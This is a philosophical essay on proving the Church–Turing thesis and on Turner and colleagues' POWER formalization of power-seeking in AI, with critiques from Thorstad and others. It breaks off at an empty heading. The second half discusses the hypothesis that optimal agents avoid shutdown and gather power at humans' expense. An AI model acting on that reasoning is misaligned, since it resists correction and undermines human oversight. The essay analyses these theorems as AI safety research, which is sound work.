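### Proofs about informal concepts

A common argument that the thesis cannot be proved is that theorems connect only mathematical notions, and one side of the thesis is informal. Antonutti Marfori and Horsten, in *Human-Effective Computability*, attribute this argument to several philosophers and note that it is controversial.

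Mendelson thought the view that the thesis cannot be proved was plainly wrong, because half of it already has a proof. Every function that a Turing machine computes is effectively calculable, since a person can follow the machine's table by rote. Mendelson considered this argument as clear a proof as any he had seen in mathematics, although it involves the informal notion of effective calculability. *Squeezing Church's Thesis Again* (Smith 2010) adds the diagonal argument that some calculable functions are not primitive recursive. Mathematicians accept this as a proof, although its conclusion is also about what people can calculate.

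These examples show that a statement containing an informal term can still be proved. Each requires only that people recognize a particular method. The other half of the thesis, that a Turing machine can compute every calculable function, is harder to prove because it covers all methods, including those nobody has thought of.

Urquhart (2001), in *The Church Thesis*, a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, described how a proof of the whole thesis could go:

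1. Find axioms that are clearly true of the informal notion.
2. Show that a formally defined notion satisfies the same axioms.
3. Prove that any notion satisfying the axioms has the same extension as the formal one.

Urquhart thought that logicians had come very close to such a proof, but questioned whether anyone had a satisfactory answer to step 1.

### Axioms for calculation

Robin Gandy, a student of Turing's, made the first attempt at axioms in 1980, and Wilfried Sieg continued his work. Sieg begins with the limits Turing placed on a person who computes. *Church's Thesis and the Conceptual Analysis of Computability* (Rescorla, 2007) lists Sieg's version of these limits as five conditions on what the person perceives, keeps in mind and does at each step. Sieg also wrote axioms in the language of set theory that describe each stage of a calculation as a finite set whose members are finite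 sets, and so on.

Sieg hoped that such an analysis would let logicians "bypass theses altogether". Whatever satisfied the axioms would count as calculable, and the rest would be mathematics. But if "calculable" just means "satisfies the axioms", the result is a definition, and Post's objection to Church applies again. If the word keeps its ordinary meaning, someone still has to judge whether the axioms are true of ordinary calculation. Gödel later doubted one of them, the limit to finitely many states of mind, on the grounds that the mind is constantly developing and the number of its distinguishable states might grow without limit. This does not seem to defeat a thesis about rote calculation, because a person who develops new abilities halfway through is no longer just following the rules they started with.

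Dershowitz and Gurevich try to avoid such questions by saying very little about the person. Informally, they make four assumptions:

1. For each valid input, an algorithm determines a sequence of states.
2. Each state is a structure in the logician's sense, i.e. a set of objects with operations on them, and it does not matter what the objects are made of.
3. Some fixed, finite description governs every step.
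4. At the start, only undeniably computable operations are available.

In Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, for example, a state consists of two numbers, a and b. Each step replaces them with b and the remainder when a is divided by b, until the second number is 0. Starting from 48 and 18, the steps give 18 and 12, then 12 and 6, then 6 and 0, so the answer is 6. The third assumption excludes a step such as "check whether any number solves this equation", because it would mean examining an unlimited part of the state at once. The fourth excludes an algorithm that starts with a complete table of which Turing machines stop.

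Dershowitz and Gurevich derive from the first three assumptions that every algorithm behaves like a simple kind of program, which they call an abstract state machine. They add the fourth assumption to prove that every numerical function an algorithm calculates is recursive.

On Sieg's axioms, dividing one number by another is not a single step, because the numbers may have more digits than a person can take in. Dershowitz and Gurevich allow steps of any size, provided that they are effective, and their first three assumptions apply even to algorithms for complex numbers, which nobody can write out in full. They therefore assume less than Sieg about who is calculating, but need the fourth assumption to rule out algorithms that start with impossible operations. That assumption is fairly safe, because it only requires agreement on a few clear cases, such as adding 1. One can still doubt whether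 every method people could follow proceeds in the way the other three describe.

In 2013, Saul Kripke proposed a proof that treats a computation as a deduction from its instructions, rather than starting with the person who carries it out. For example, "put 2 in r" followed by "add 3 to r" entails that r is now 5. If first-order logic can express every step of every mathematical argument, a claim philosophers call Hilbert's thesis, then the completeness theorem guarantees a formal derivation of the result, and a Turing machine can find it by listing derivations. Hilbert's thesis is the only part of this argument that is not a theorem. But "mathematical argument" is also an informal concept, so Kripke has replaced the Church–Turing thesis with another claim of the same kind. The new claim may be easier to believe, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Turing would have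 thought it, too, could rest only on intuition.

### Smith's squeeze

Smith treats calculability the way Kreisel treated validity. His narrow concept is recursiveness, since everyone agrees that a person can calculate any recursive function. The hard part is finding a wide concept that obviously includes every calculable function but can be proved to include only recursive ones.

Smith thinks Turing's description of a person computing is too strict for this purpose because it assumes a workspace of fixed shape. People doing long calculations insert extra pages where they need them and throw away old ones. Smith therefore uses the much more liberal machines that the Soviet mathematicians Andrei Kolmogorov and Vladimir Uspenskii described in 1958.

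In a Kolmogorov–Uspenskii machine, cells hold symbols from a finite alphabet, and arrows connect the cells in any arrangement, as long as the number of arrows leaving each cell stays below a fixed limit. Only a patch of limited size is active at each step. Following a finite list of instructions, the machine may replace that patch, adding new cells and arrows, and then move the active area a limited distance along the network. The limits are fixed for each machine but can be as large as one likes, so a single step might rearrange billions of cells. Nobody calculates in such steps, but the wide concept can include too much as long as it leaves nothing out.

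Smith then asks how a method could fail to fit the Kolmogorov–Uspenskii model. If it used infinitely many basic symbols, nobody could tell them all apart. If there were no limit on the size of the patch or the length of the jump in each step, the person would need abilities that kept growing during the calculation. If it had an infinite list of instructions, nobody could learn it. Smith concludes that every algorithmically calculable function can be computed by some Kolmogorov–Uspenskii machine.

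The rest is a theorem. We can code each state of the network as a number. Because each step changes only a limited patch, the function that gives the state after j steps from input n is primitive recursive. To find the machine's answer, we search for the first step at which it has stopped and decode the result. The function the machine computes is therefore recursive, so the wide concept and the narrow one have the same extension.

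Dershowitz and Gurevich write that an algorithm need not satisfy the constraints on a Kolmogorov–Uspenskii machine's states, which could threaten Smith's claim that these machines leave nothing out. Euclid's method, as described above, replaces whole numbers in one step, and no patch of fixed size can hold numbers of every length. But a person carrying out the method on paper works digit by digit, and some Kolmogorov–Uspenskii machine can do that. Smith's squeeze only needs every calculable function to have such a machine. It does not need the stronger claim that Gurevich, in *On Kolmogorov Machines and Related Issues*, reads Kolmogorov and Uspenskii as making, which is that every computation that performs one restricted local action at a time is itself a computation of one of their machines.

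Smith thinks the argument deserves to be called a proof if the diagonal argument does. The everyday idea of computing leaves open whether people or machines do the computing, and whether they must be able to do it in practice. Smith therefore first narrows it to what an agent with fixed, finite abilities could do by following simple instructions, without limits on time or space. As with validity, the squeezing argument applies to an informal concept that logicians have already sharpened, not to the everyday one.

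### Minds that might do more

*In Defense of the Unprovability of the Church-Turing Thesis* (Bringsjord and Naveen Sundar G., 2010) rejects Smith's proof. It calls the thesis "intrinsically cognitive" and holds that it is false as well as unprovable, because the human mind effortlessly hypercomputes, meaning it does things no Turing machine can do.

If they are right about the mind, this threatens only one step of the squeeze, the claim that every calculable function falls under the wide concept. The other two steps are a proof that people can calculate recursive functions and a theorem about exact concepts. Suppose someone can name the value of an uncomputable function for any input. If they simply see the answer, they are not following a method. Rescorla makes this point about Turing's conditions, which allow that someone could have such a faculty but do not count using it as computing.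 To refute the thesis, the person would have to get the answers by following instructions that someone else could also follow without insight. The claim about minds is therefore compatible with the thesis, at least as Smith and Turing understood it.

There is also reason to doubt that going beyond Turing machines is effortless. If it were, it would be surprising that people failed for so long to predict the behavior of Post's simple rule for rewriting strings.

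The Hungarian logician László Kalmár raised a subtler objection in 1959. He accepted that people can calculate every recursive function, but argued that the converse was implausible. No Turing machine computes the function that gives the number of steps a machine takes before it stops, or 0 if it never stops. Kalmár's argument, adapted to this function, is that a person can run the machine step by step while looking for a proof, by any correct means, that it never stops. If every machine that never stops has such a proof, then eventually either the machine stops or the person finds a proof, so the function seems to be calculable. According to Kalmár, someone who accepts the thesis must therefore believe that some machine never stops although no correct proof of any kind could show this, and he found that very hard to believe.

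This conclusion follows only if a person can follow the instruction "look for a proof by any correct means" by rote, which requires a list of the correct means of proof in advance. If a machine could produce that list, and every machine that never stops had a proof that it never stops, then a machine could carry out Kalmár's procedure and compute the uncomputable function. So either some true statements that a machine never stops have no proof, or no fixed list of rules includes all correct means of proof. The second possibility is unsurprising, because mathematicians sometimes adopt new axioms, and doing so takes the kind of insight that the definition of a method excludes.

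### Open texture

Kalmár also thought that the extension of the concept of calculability keeps changing as mathematics develops, so no exact definition could fix it permanently. In 2006, Stewart Shapiro developed a more moderate version of this idea using the Austrian philosopher Friedrich Waismann's notion of open texture. A concept has open texture if the way people have used it so far leaves some possible cases undecided. Waismann's example was an animal that looks like a cat but grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. Our use of the word "cat" doesn't settle whether such an animal is a cat.

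Shapiro argues that mathematical concepts can be open in the same way. Leonhard Euler observed that the number of corners of a polyhedron minus its edges plus its faces is 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a solid shaped like a square picture frame gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. Mathematicians could treat the frame as a counterexample or decide that it is not a polyhedron, and their earlier use of the word did not settle which. In Shapiro's view, calculability was open like this before the 1930s. Earlier use of the word did not settle whether a method that takes longer than the age of the universe counts, or whether a function is calculable if a program for it exists but nobody knows which one it is. The logicians of the 1930s partly fixed the concept by deciding such questions. Turing also noticed the problem. In a manuscript published in 2004, he compared "systematic method" with "vegetable",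 a word people generally understand even though it is unclear whether it applies to rhubarb or fossilized trees.

If Shapiro is right, nobody can prove that the 1936 definitions match the earlier concept, because that concept had no definite extension. Smith largely agrees, since he says that the everyday idea could have developed in several directions, but he takes the thesis to be about the concept after it was sharpened. Much of their dispute is therefore about which claim to call the Church–Turing thesis.

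Most of the decisions made in the 1930s widened the concept of computability by ignoring limits on time, paper and knowledge, so reversing them would not threaten the unsolvability results. Those results would be at risk only if the informal concept had left open whether flashes of insight count as part of a method. Dershowitz and Gurevich think that when Hilbert asked for a decision procedure, he clearly wanted operations that a mathematician could carry out mechanically and without ingenuity. The exclusion of insight was therefore apparently settled before anyone had a formal definition.

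### Numerals that give away the answer

All the arguments so far concern what people do with symbols, but the thesis is usually stated for functions of numbers. Rescorla thinks this gap has been overlooked. A Turing machine turns strings of symbols into strings, and it computes a function of numbers only if we specify which string stands for which number.

Suppose people wrote each number in decimal with a mark at the end, a plus if the program with that number eventually stops and a minus if it runs forever. The numeral for 17 would be 17+ if program 17 stops and 17− if it doesn't. A machine could then "compute" which programs stop by reading the mark and answering 1 for a plus and 0 for a minus. The answers also need marks, but there are only two answers, so the right marks can be part of the machine's table. The machine follows all of Turing's rules, yet it apparently does what he proved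 impossible.

The problem with this notation is that nobody could use it. The numeral for program 17 encodes whether the program stops, so a person would have to find that out before they could write the numeral and ask the machine.

Rescorla's own example hides the information better, because every string of strokes is a numeral. Strings with an even number of strokes stand, in order, for the numbers of programs that stop, and strings with an odd number stand for the rest. Suppose that programs 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on stop, while 0, 1, 4, 6 and so on do not. The numerals would begin like this:

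| Strokes | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 8 | 6 |

The machine only checks whether the number of strokes is even. If it is, the machine prints three strokes, which stand for 1, and otherwise it prints one stroke, which stands for 0. The trouble here affects reading as well as writing, since there is no method for working out which number a long string of strokes stands for.

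To exclude such cases, Rescorla requires that the notation be computable, meaning that a person can work out mechanically which number a symbol stands for. He then gives a short argument for the thesis. If a function is calculable, a person can read a number written in ordinary strokes, calculate the function's value and write that value in strokes. This method turns strings into strings, so by Turing's analysis a machine can carry it out.

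Rescorla therefore accepts the thesis. He denies only that Turing explained what it means to calculate a function of numbers. If the explanation mentions one particular notation, such as strokes, it leaves out what someone using strokes has in common with a Babylonian calculating in base 60. If it allows any computable notation, it uses the very concept it was meant to explain. Requiring the function to be computable in every notation doesn't help either, because Shapiro proved that hardly any functions meet that condition. For all but finitely many inputs, such a function must either give the same value or return its input.

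Shapiro suggested in 1982 that a notation is acceptable if a person can mechanically get from any numeral to the next. The marked numerals fail this test, because to get from 17+ to the numeral for 18 one has to know whether program 18 stops. The test is not circular, since it involves only turning strings into strings. It admits the same notations as Rescorla's requirement if each number has exactly one numeral, but the two conditions can differ if a number may have several. Rescorla objects that being able to count in a notation is merely a consequence of what makes the notation usable, which is that people can read it. This is a reasonable objection to an account of meaning, but Shapiro's test is enough for someone who wants only to know which functions are calculable, and Rescorla himself says that his argument makes no difference to the mathematics.

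Quinon (2020), in *The Anti-Mechanist Argument Based on Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, finds a larger circle. Some philosophers try to exclude the non-standard models of Peano arithmetic by requiring that addition and multiplication be computable. Stanley Tennenbaum proved in 1959 that this requirement excludes every countable non-standard model. But computability is itself defined for numbers or for symbols that represent them, so the concepts of number and computability are each explained in terms of the other. Quinon thinks the only way out of such circles is to decide, somewhat arbitrarily, which meaning is intended.

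### The thesis as an explication

Such a decision is much easier to accept in an explication than in an analysis. In 2019 Quinon argued that the step from the everyday concept of computation to the formal one follows Carnap's scheme. Church's and Turing's definitions have the same extension but pick out different properties. Church's is about which values one can derive by substitution, while Turing's is about what a limited device can do. Similarly, the triangles with three equal sides are exactly those with three equal angles, but having equal sides is a different property from having equal angles. If a definition had to state what "calculable" means, Church and Turing could not both have succeeded. Carnap didn't require this of an explicatum, so both definitions can be good. One may still be better for a given purpose, and Turing's was better for persuading people that it leaves nothing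 out.

De Benedetto (2021), in *Explication as a Three-Step Procedure*, traces Sieg's axioms back to Turing's analysis and those of Dershowitz and Gurevich to Kolmogorov's. Turing's analysis produced what he calls "computorability", which concerns what a person can compute, and Kolmogorov's produced "algorithmability", which concerns algorithms as such. De Benedetto thinks that Carnap's two steps of explication, clarification and replacement, hide the difference between these notions, so he adds a step between them, where people sharpen the clarified concept but do not yet fully formalize it. At that stage, Turing's human computer and Kolmogorov's local steps are already different ideas, before anyone has written axioms.

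This resembles Smith's distinction between the everyday idea, the sharpened notion and the formal definitions, except that De Benedetto finds two sharpened notions where Smith has one. It also makes the conflict between proof and explication look smaller. Carnap's remark that an explicatum cannot be correct fits the early steps, where people choose what to ignore. At the last step, the sharpened notion may be definite enough for an argument to show that the formal definition matches it, as Smith's squeezing argument does. The unsolvability results then hold for any method that falls under the sharpened notion, and a critic who doubts this must describe a method that the sharpening left out, because objecting that "method" is vague is no longer enough.

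### What a proof would settle

If one accepts Smith's premises, or those of Dershowitz and Gurevich, no method that a person can follow by rote will decide which machines stop or which first-order sentences are valid. Few logicians doubted this before these proofs, but a proof adds a short list of premises, so anyone who claims a counterexample must say which of them is false. Those premises still depend on judgments about the informal concept. However, logicians can compare proofs with different premises, and it would be surprising if Turing's limits on a person and the much looser limits of Kolmogorov and Uspenskii were wrong in exactly the same way.

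A proof of the thesis would not settle what machines can compute. Suppose a Turing machine performed its first operation in one moment, its second in half a moment, its third in a quarter, and so on. The times add up to two moments, so the machine would complete infinitely many operations by then. To find out whether another machine halts, it could write 0, simulate the other machine, and change the 0 to 1 if the simulation halts. After two moments the answer would be correct. This is not a counterexample to the thesis, because no person following rules could work that way. Whether the laws of physics allow any machine to compute more than such a person can is a separate question.

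A proof also wouldn't settle what mathematicians can find out when they use ingenuity. Kreisel distinguished calculation by rote from what he called human-effective computability. Roughly, a function is computable in this second sense if, for every input, an idealized mathematician could prove its value by any convincing means of proof. Kreisel believed that Turing had conflated the two notions and wrongly assumed that the same reasons support the thesis for both. He also thought the second notion was much harder to make exact, because it is unclear which idealization of a mathematician is the right one.

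## Power as average attainable reward

Unlike validity and effective calculability, which were already concepts about rules and symbols when logicians defined them, power is a concept from ordinary life. The word covers a minister's authority, a rich family's influence and a weightlifter's strength. One prominent account in philosophy, the dispositional view, holds that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. Money gives people power in this sense because they can spend it on almost anything. Someone tied to a chair has little power because they can achieve almost none of the goals they might have.

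In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) turned this account into a formula they call POWER. Critics have challenged whether the formula captures what people mean by power and, separately, whether the theorems about it have any bearing on real AI systems.

### Why AI safety researchers wanted a formula

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012, that intelligent agents with very different final goals would share some intermediate ones. Staying in operation, gathering resources and keeping options open help with almost any goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot that has to fetch coffee, which it cannot do if it is switched off. Researchers call this idea instrumental convergence, and many fear that a very capable AI system would therefore seek power over people even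 if nobody had given it that aim.

Skeptics, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the psychologist Steven Pinker, replied that machines need not have human instincts for domination. The dispute was hard to settle because nobody had defined exactly what it means for an agent to have power, or for agents to "tend" to seek it. Alexander Turner, then at Oregon State University, and his colleagues wanted to define both terms mathematically so that part of the dispute could be settled by proof.

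### Markov decision processes

They worked with Markov decision processes (MDPs), the standard models in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which programs learn from rewards. An MDP has finite sets of states and actions. For each state and action, it gives the probability of each possible next state. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state.

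A reward function assigns a number to each state, and the agent receives that number every time it is in the state. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every state. To compare policies, one adds up the rewards over time, but gives later rewards less weight. The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, determines how much less. If the rewards are r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, the total value is

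r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

A reward of 1 at every step is worth 10 in total if γ is 0.9, and 100 if γ is 0.99. An agent with γ close to 1 is patient. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected value from any state. The optimal value of a state s, written V*(s), is the value of starting at s and following an optimal policy.

### The definition and its two repairs

For a single reward function, V*(s) measures how well an agent starting at s can achieve the goal that the function represents. The average of V*(s) over many reward functions is therefore a natural measure of the agent's ability to achieve a range of goals. Turner and his colleagues start from this average and find two faults in it.

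First, V*(s) includes the reward for being in s now. The agent cannot change that reward, so it should not count as power over the future, and the definition subtracts it.

The second fault is that the average usually grows without limit as γ approaches 1, because the agent adds up rewards over a longer and longer future. They multiply by (1 − γ)/γ to prevent this. The rewards from the next step onwards have the weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ), so multiplying by the inverse makes the weights add up to 1. With both repairs, the definition is

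POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)],

where R(s) is the reward of s itself and E stands for the average over reward functions, weighted by how probable each one is. POWER is thus the average reward per step, with earlier steps counting for more, that an optimal agent will get from the next step on. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, so does POWER.

The definition averages over reward functions, so it requires a probability distribution over them. The simplest choice is to draw each state's reward independently, with every number between 0 and 1 equally likely.

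Under this choice, an agent in a permanent shutdown state receives the same reward r at every step, so V* is r/(1 − γ). Subtracting r leaves rγ/(1 − γ), and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ gives r. The average of r is 1/2, so the shutdown state has a POWER of 1/2, whatever γ is.

If an agent can move from a state to any one of n permanent states, an optimal agent picks the one with the highest reward. The same calculation then shows that the starting state's POWER is the average of the highest of n random numbers. All n numbers are below x with probability xⁿ, so the highest exceeds x with probability 1 − xⁿ. Integrating this probability over x from 0 to 1 gives 1 − 1/(n + 1) = n/(n + 1).

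| Permanent states to choose from | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POWER | 1/2 | 2/3 | 3/4 | 10/11 | 100/101 |

Going from one option to two adds much more than going from ten to a hundred, which seems right for a measure of power. Shutdown scores 1/2 because that is the average reward an agent gets without any choice. An agent that can do nothing has no power in the everyday sense, so 1/2 serves as the zero point of the scale.

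The formula also handles options that are only partly available. In an example from Turner and colleagues, the agent can stay where it is or visit a neighbouring state, but it must return on the next step. Its POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ). When γ is near 0, this is close to 2/3, the score for two full options. It falls to 7/12 as γ approaches 1, because a patient agent is affected more by having access to the neighbouring state only every other step.

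They also prove that if two states can each reach the other in one step, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ times the range of possible rewards. For γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the difference is at most 0.01. For a patient agent, then, only a step that it cannot immediately reverse can greatly reduce its POWER.

### More options, more POWER, and what "most" means

POWER depends on the distribution of rewards. If it is certain that only the shutdown state has any reward, then that state has the highest POWER. More options therefore don't always mean more POWER. Turner and his colleagues prove that they do for most reward functions, but this result depends heavily on how they define "most".

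A reward function can be rearranged so that the same numbers go to different states. Suppose there are three permanent states, shutdown, A and B, with rewards 3, 1 and 2, and the agent can either shut down or enter a hall that leads to A or B. The three rewards can be assigned in six ways. Shutdown gets the 3 in two of them, and A or B gets it in the other four, which gives the hall more POWER than shutdown. Turner and his colleagues compare this to a vote, which the hall wins here by four to two. With n alternatives to shutdown and no two equal rewards, shutdown gets only one vote in n + 1.

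They rearrange whole probability distributions in the same way. One state has at least as much POWER as another "for most" distributions if, for any starting distribution, at least as many of its rearrangements give the first state more POWER as give the second more. This allows ties, so "most" can mean exactly half. They prove that this holds for every γ if the first state's options contain a copy of the second's, meaning that swapping some pairs of states turns everything an agent could usefully do from the second state into something it could do from the first.

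The proof pairs reward distributions. If a distribution gives the state with fewer options more POWER, swapping its rewards in the same way as the states produces one that favors the state with more options. Different distributions of the first kind lead to different ones of the second, so the first kind can never be a majority. If the state with more options also has a useful option that the other lacks, the two states cannot have equal POWER under every distribution.

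A second theorem applies when an agent chooses between two actions and the options beyond one contain a copy of those beyond the other. If the agent can reach each set of states only by taking the corresponding action, the action with more options is optimal for most reward functions. A third theorem applies to agents that care only about long-run average reward. For most reward functions, it is not optimal for them to end up in any particular permanent state if they can choose others, and shutdown is usually one such state. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, a ghost can kill the player immediately in one direction, while thousands of possible futures remain in the other. If the game awarded points differently but kept its other rules, staying alive would still be better under most ways of awarding points.

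Each reward function in these theorems stands for a single goal, and the theorems are about how many of those goals an agent serves best by keeping its options open. They don't assume that the agent wants power.

This does not follow from the definition alone, because seeking POWER can be a detour. Suppose an agent can go straight to a hall with two permanent rooms, or first to a waiting area, where it can stay forever or go on to the hall. With independent rewards and γ close to 1, the waiting area has a POWER of 3/4 and the hall only 2/3. But staying in the waiting area is optimal only one time in three, and otherwise the agent does better to go straight to the hall. Turner and his colleagues use an example with these numbers to show that having more POWER does not make an action more likely to be optimal.

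### What the definition made clearer

Adam Shimi, in *Alex Turner's Research, Comprehensive Information Gathering*, called the formalization "a great example of good deconfusion". Deconfusion is AI safety researchers' word for making a muddled concept clear enough to reason about. Shimi had spent a month in 2021 studying the work and discussing it with Turner. He liked that the definition was simple, had an intuitive meaning, used only basic mathematics, and helped with the question Turner made it to answer, which was whether competence necessarily involves seeking power. He also valued the conjectures it suggested, such as that a bigger difference in options produces a bigger majority of reward functions that favour seeking power.

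These are close to Carnap's requirements of exactness, simplicity and fruitfulness. Shimi says less about similarity, remarking only that the meaning is intuitive. The formula makes a discovery possible. People could already say that staying alive is useful for many goals, but without the formula they could not have said that this depends on a symmetry in the environment, or shown a case in which seeking more options wastes time.

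### Ten ways of counting sheep

The worked values show that we can make a shutdown state look powerful by replacing it with one that leads to ten permanent states, all harmless and sealed off from the rest of the world. The agent might count sheep in one and goats in another. The formula gives the state that leads to them a POWER of 10/11, but gives only 2/3 to a hall that leads to two permanent outcomes in the real world. This doesn't match the ordinary concept of power, since we wouldn't call a prisoner powerful for being able to choose among ten colours for the cell walls.

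This is a numerical version of an example from the philosopher David Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). Thorstad imagines Dreamland, a large network of states in which the agent can move from any state to any other but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem about forks implies that entering it is optimal for most reward functions.

Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. If defenders of the theorems accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, then we can easily make dangerous agents harmless by offering them a Dreamland. If they reply that any sophisticated agent would notice that the states in Dreamland are much alike, and value them alike, they give up counting states, which the argument that agents will avoid shutdown also relied on.

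He uses the dilemma against claims about risk, but it also tests how well POWER matches the informal concept of power. A defender can blame the distribution of rewards instead of the formula. When each reward is drawn independently, counting sheep and counting goats are no more likely to have similar rewards than curing cancer and causing a war. If we give the ten sealed states the same reward, they act as a single option, and the POWER of the state that leads to them falls to 1/2. The hall's POWER is still 2/3, so the hall now ranks higher, as common sense expects.

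The vote does not produce this order, however. Suppose the ten sealed states share one random reward, while the two real outcomes have their own independent ones. Rearranging the rewards among these twelve states gives 66 different distributions, depending on which two states get the independent rewards. The sealed side has more POWER in 45 of them, the two sides tie in 20, and the hall has more only in the one we started from, which is also the only one that treats all the sealed states alike. The theorem is true, but the majority here excludes the one distribution that a sensible person would choose. Turner and his colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some rearrangements may be more likely than others, although their definition counts them equally.

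### When every action leads to a new state

A related objection is that the score depends on what counts as one state. Suppose an agent has two buttons. When it is switched on, they lead to two different permanent outcomes, and when it is switched off, both lead to the same one. With independent rewards, being on scores 2/3 and being off scores 1/2. If the state description also records the last button pressed, "off after the left button" and "off after the right button" become separate states with independent rewards. Being off then also scores 2/3, although the agent can do no more than before.

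The general version of this argument comes from a commenter in *TurnTrout comments on Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, a forum discussion of a 2021 draft report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. TurnTrout is Turner's forum name. If every sequence of actions leads to a different state, and every state offers the same number of actions, the states form a tree whose branches all look alike. If rewards are also independent, every state the agent could be in at a given time has the same POWER. The commenter's example was a student who writes about each of their actions in a blog that nobody reads. If the model includes the contents of the blog, the student's decisions make no difference to their POWER.

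Turner replied that this was a "really weird" way to model the situation. He argued that finding a model with strange results does not make POWER a bad formalization, and that people who use it should check that their conclusions hold under plausible modelling choices. He noted that POWER is defined for any bounded distribution, not only for independent rewards. After many hours of thought, he considered POWER a very good proxy for intuitive power.

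The commenter answered that this can happen without anyone trying to break the formula. A model of the real world might specify the position of every atom, and then almost any difference in what an agent does would lead to a different state. Turner also objected that the record in the example goes on listing an agent's choices after the agent has been destroyed, whereas a security camera would stop recording them. The commenter suggested imagining a robot that is sealed in a box instead of destroyed. It can still move its arms, and every movement changes the state of the world, but it has no influence outside the box.

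The robot in the box shows that the objection does not depend on anything supernatural. The remedy is the same as for Dreamland: if the reward functions ignore the record of button presses, the two "off" states always have equal rewards, and being switched off scores 1/2 again. Turner made this point himself, since he expects the goals that people give to AI systems to be structured and not depend on arbitrary details. By the end, the commenter also accepted that POWER may match the intuitive concept well in many simple environments, such as small grids that an agent navigates.

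The formula does not determine which differences between states matter. Someone has to decide that, either when describing the states or when choosing the distribution of rewards, by asking which outcomes people or agents might reasonably care about. That is a large part of what we wanted to know when we asked how much power someone has. Rescorla's rigged numerals raised a similar problem for Turing machines, but requiring that a person be able to read the notation mechanically excludes them. Nobody in this dispute proposed a comparable test for bad descriptions of states, and requiring them to be "plausible" does not provide one.

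### Spending options, missing options and other people

Other mismatches have less to do with how one describes the states. As the commenter pointed out, paying college tuition or getting a vaccine does not make a person less powerful, although they can no longer choose whether to do it. POWER can fall in such cases. Suppose a student who can enter any of four careers chooses a course that leads to only two. In the simplest model, their POWER drops from 4/5 to 2/3. A student who keeps taking gap years still has all four options, like the agent in the waiting area.

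Turner answered that this depends on time preferences. If γ is close to 1, the student has given up part of their future, but if it is closer to 0, college increases POWER by bringing many careers within reach sooner. This explains why the formula gives different answers, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. People usually judge that someone who has used an option wisely is as powerful as before, because what they gave up was of little use to them. POWER averages over goals the person does not have, so it counts the loss of options they would never have taken.

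Optimal policies cause a different problem. Some policy has you buy the winning lottery ticket, so by the formula you have the power to win the lottery. Turner and his colleagues recognize this and offer a variant that replaces the optimal policy with the best one the agent knows about. In their example, almost all of an agent's enormous number of possible actions lead to three easily found permanent states. Two other actions, which the agent would almost never find by trying at random, lead to two further states. With rewards between 0 and 1 as before, an agent that acts at random scores 1/2, one that has found the three easy states scores 3/4, and one that knows all five scores 5/6. Knowledge therefore increases POWER in the variant, as it does in ordinary life, but someone has to specify what the agent knows.

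The formula also leaves out other people. Someone who learns Spanish gains POWER without anyone else losing any. But people who worry about power-seeking AI fear that it would gain power over humans, who would lose power as a result. Turner and his colleagues say they do not yet formally understand when POWER-seeking takes power away from others. They conjecture that patient optimal agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of other agents, but they do not prove it. Other researchers have defined power in ways that avoid some of these difficulties.

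### What the theorems say about trained systems

Even if POWER matched power perfectly, the theorems might not describe any AI system that people build. They hold for finite MDPs in which the agent always knows the state and follows an optimal policy. Turner and his colleagues point out that in many real tasks the agent cannot see the whole state, and that learned policies are rarely optimal. They say they have not proved that a superintelligent AI would seek power. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, adds that the theorems assume the agent's goal is a discounted sum of rewards collected step by step, and many goals do not have this form. He regards Turner's paper as the closest precedent for his own work, which uses decision trees instead of MDPs.

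Thorstad's objection is more basic. He distinguishes three claims: that many agents would benefit from power, that they would pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity. He could use more money, for example, but he would not rob a bank to get it. The argument for catastrophe depends on the third claim, and he thinks the theorems support at most the first two. An agent with any goal could seek a better position from which to achieve it, whether the goal is benefiting humanity, drinking green tea or saving the whales.

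Thorstad also argues that counting rearranged reward functions tells us little about any particular agent. Suppose I can help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and I value these at 1, −100, −150 and −500. There are 24 ways to rearrange these values, and in 18 of them I would rather commit one of the crimes than help her. It doesn't follow that I am lucky not to be a criminal. My upbringing made it very unlikely that I would have any of those 18 sets of values, and adding more possible crimes would not change this. He thinks an intelligent AI system with reasonably good training would be in a similar position.

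This objection is convincing if one reads "most reward functions" as "probably". Turner and his colleagues came close to that reading when they wrote that, without prior information, one should expect an arbitrary reward function to encourage power-seeking. They added that we do have prior information, because designers try to specify good reward functions, though this may be hard. Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) argues that the difficulty of choosing a good reward function "must be argued for, not assumed". The disagreement is therefore about training, which the theorems do not model.

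Thorstad's own view of training also needs support. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, what it would do if its only aim were to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It ruled out infecting everyone with tumours to speed up the research, and gave the right moral reasons. This shows that a language model can recognize a bad plan when someone describes it, but it is much weaker evidence about what a system trained to act over long periods would do.

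In *Instrumental Divergence*, Dmitri Gallow uses decision theory, without MDPs, to ask what a rational agent tends to choose if its desires are selected at random. He finds that such an agent tends to leave less to chance and to preserve its desires. According to Thorstad, Gallow also finds a tendency to preserve options. This agrees with Turner's theorems, which is some evidence that the result about options does not just come from the way MDPs represent goals. But Gallow does not think that a tendency to preserve options amounts to a tendency to seek power. Disempowering humans might close off options, for instance by leaving fewer agents to interact with. And an agent that tends to keep its options open need not try to make them as secure as possible.

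### Turner's later view

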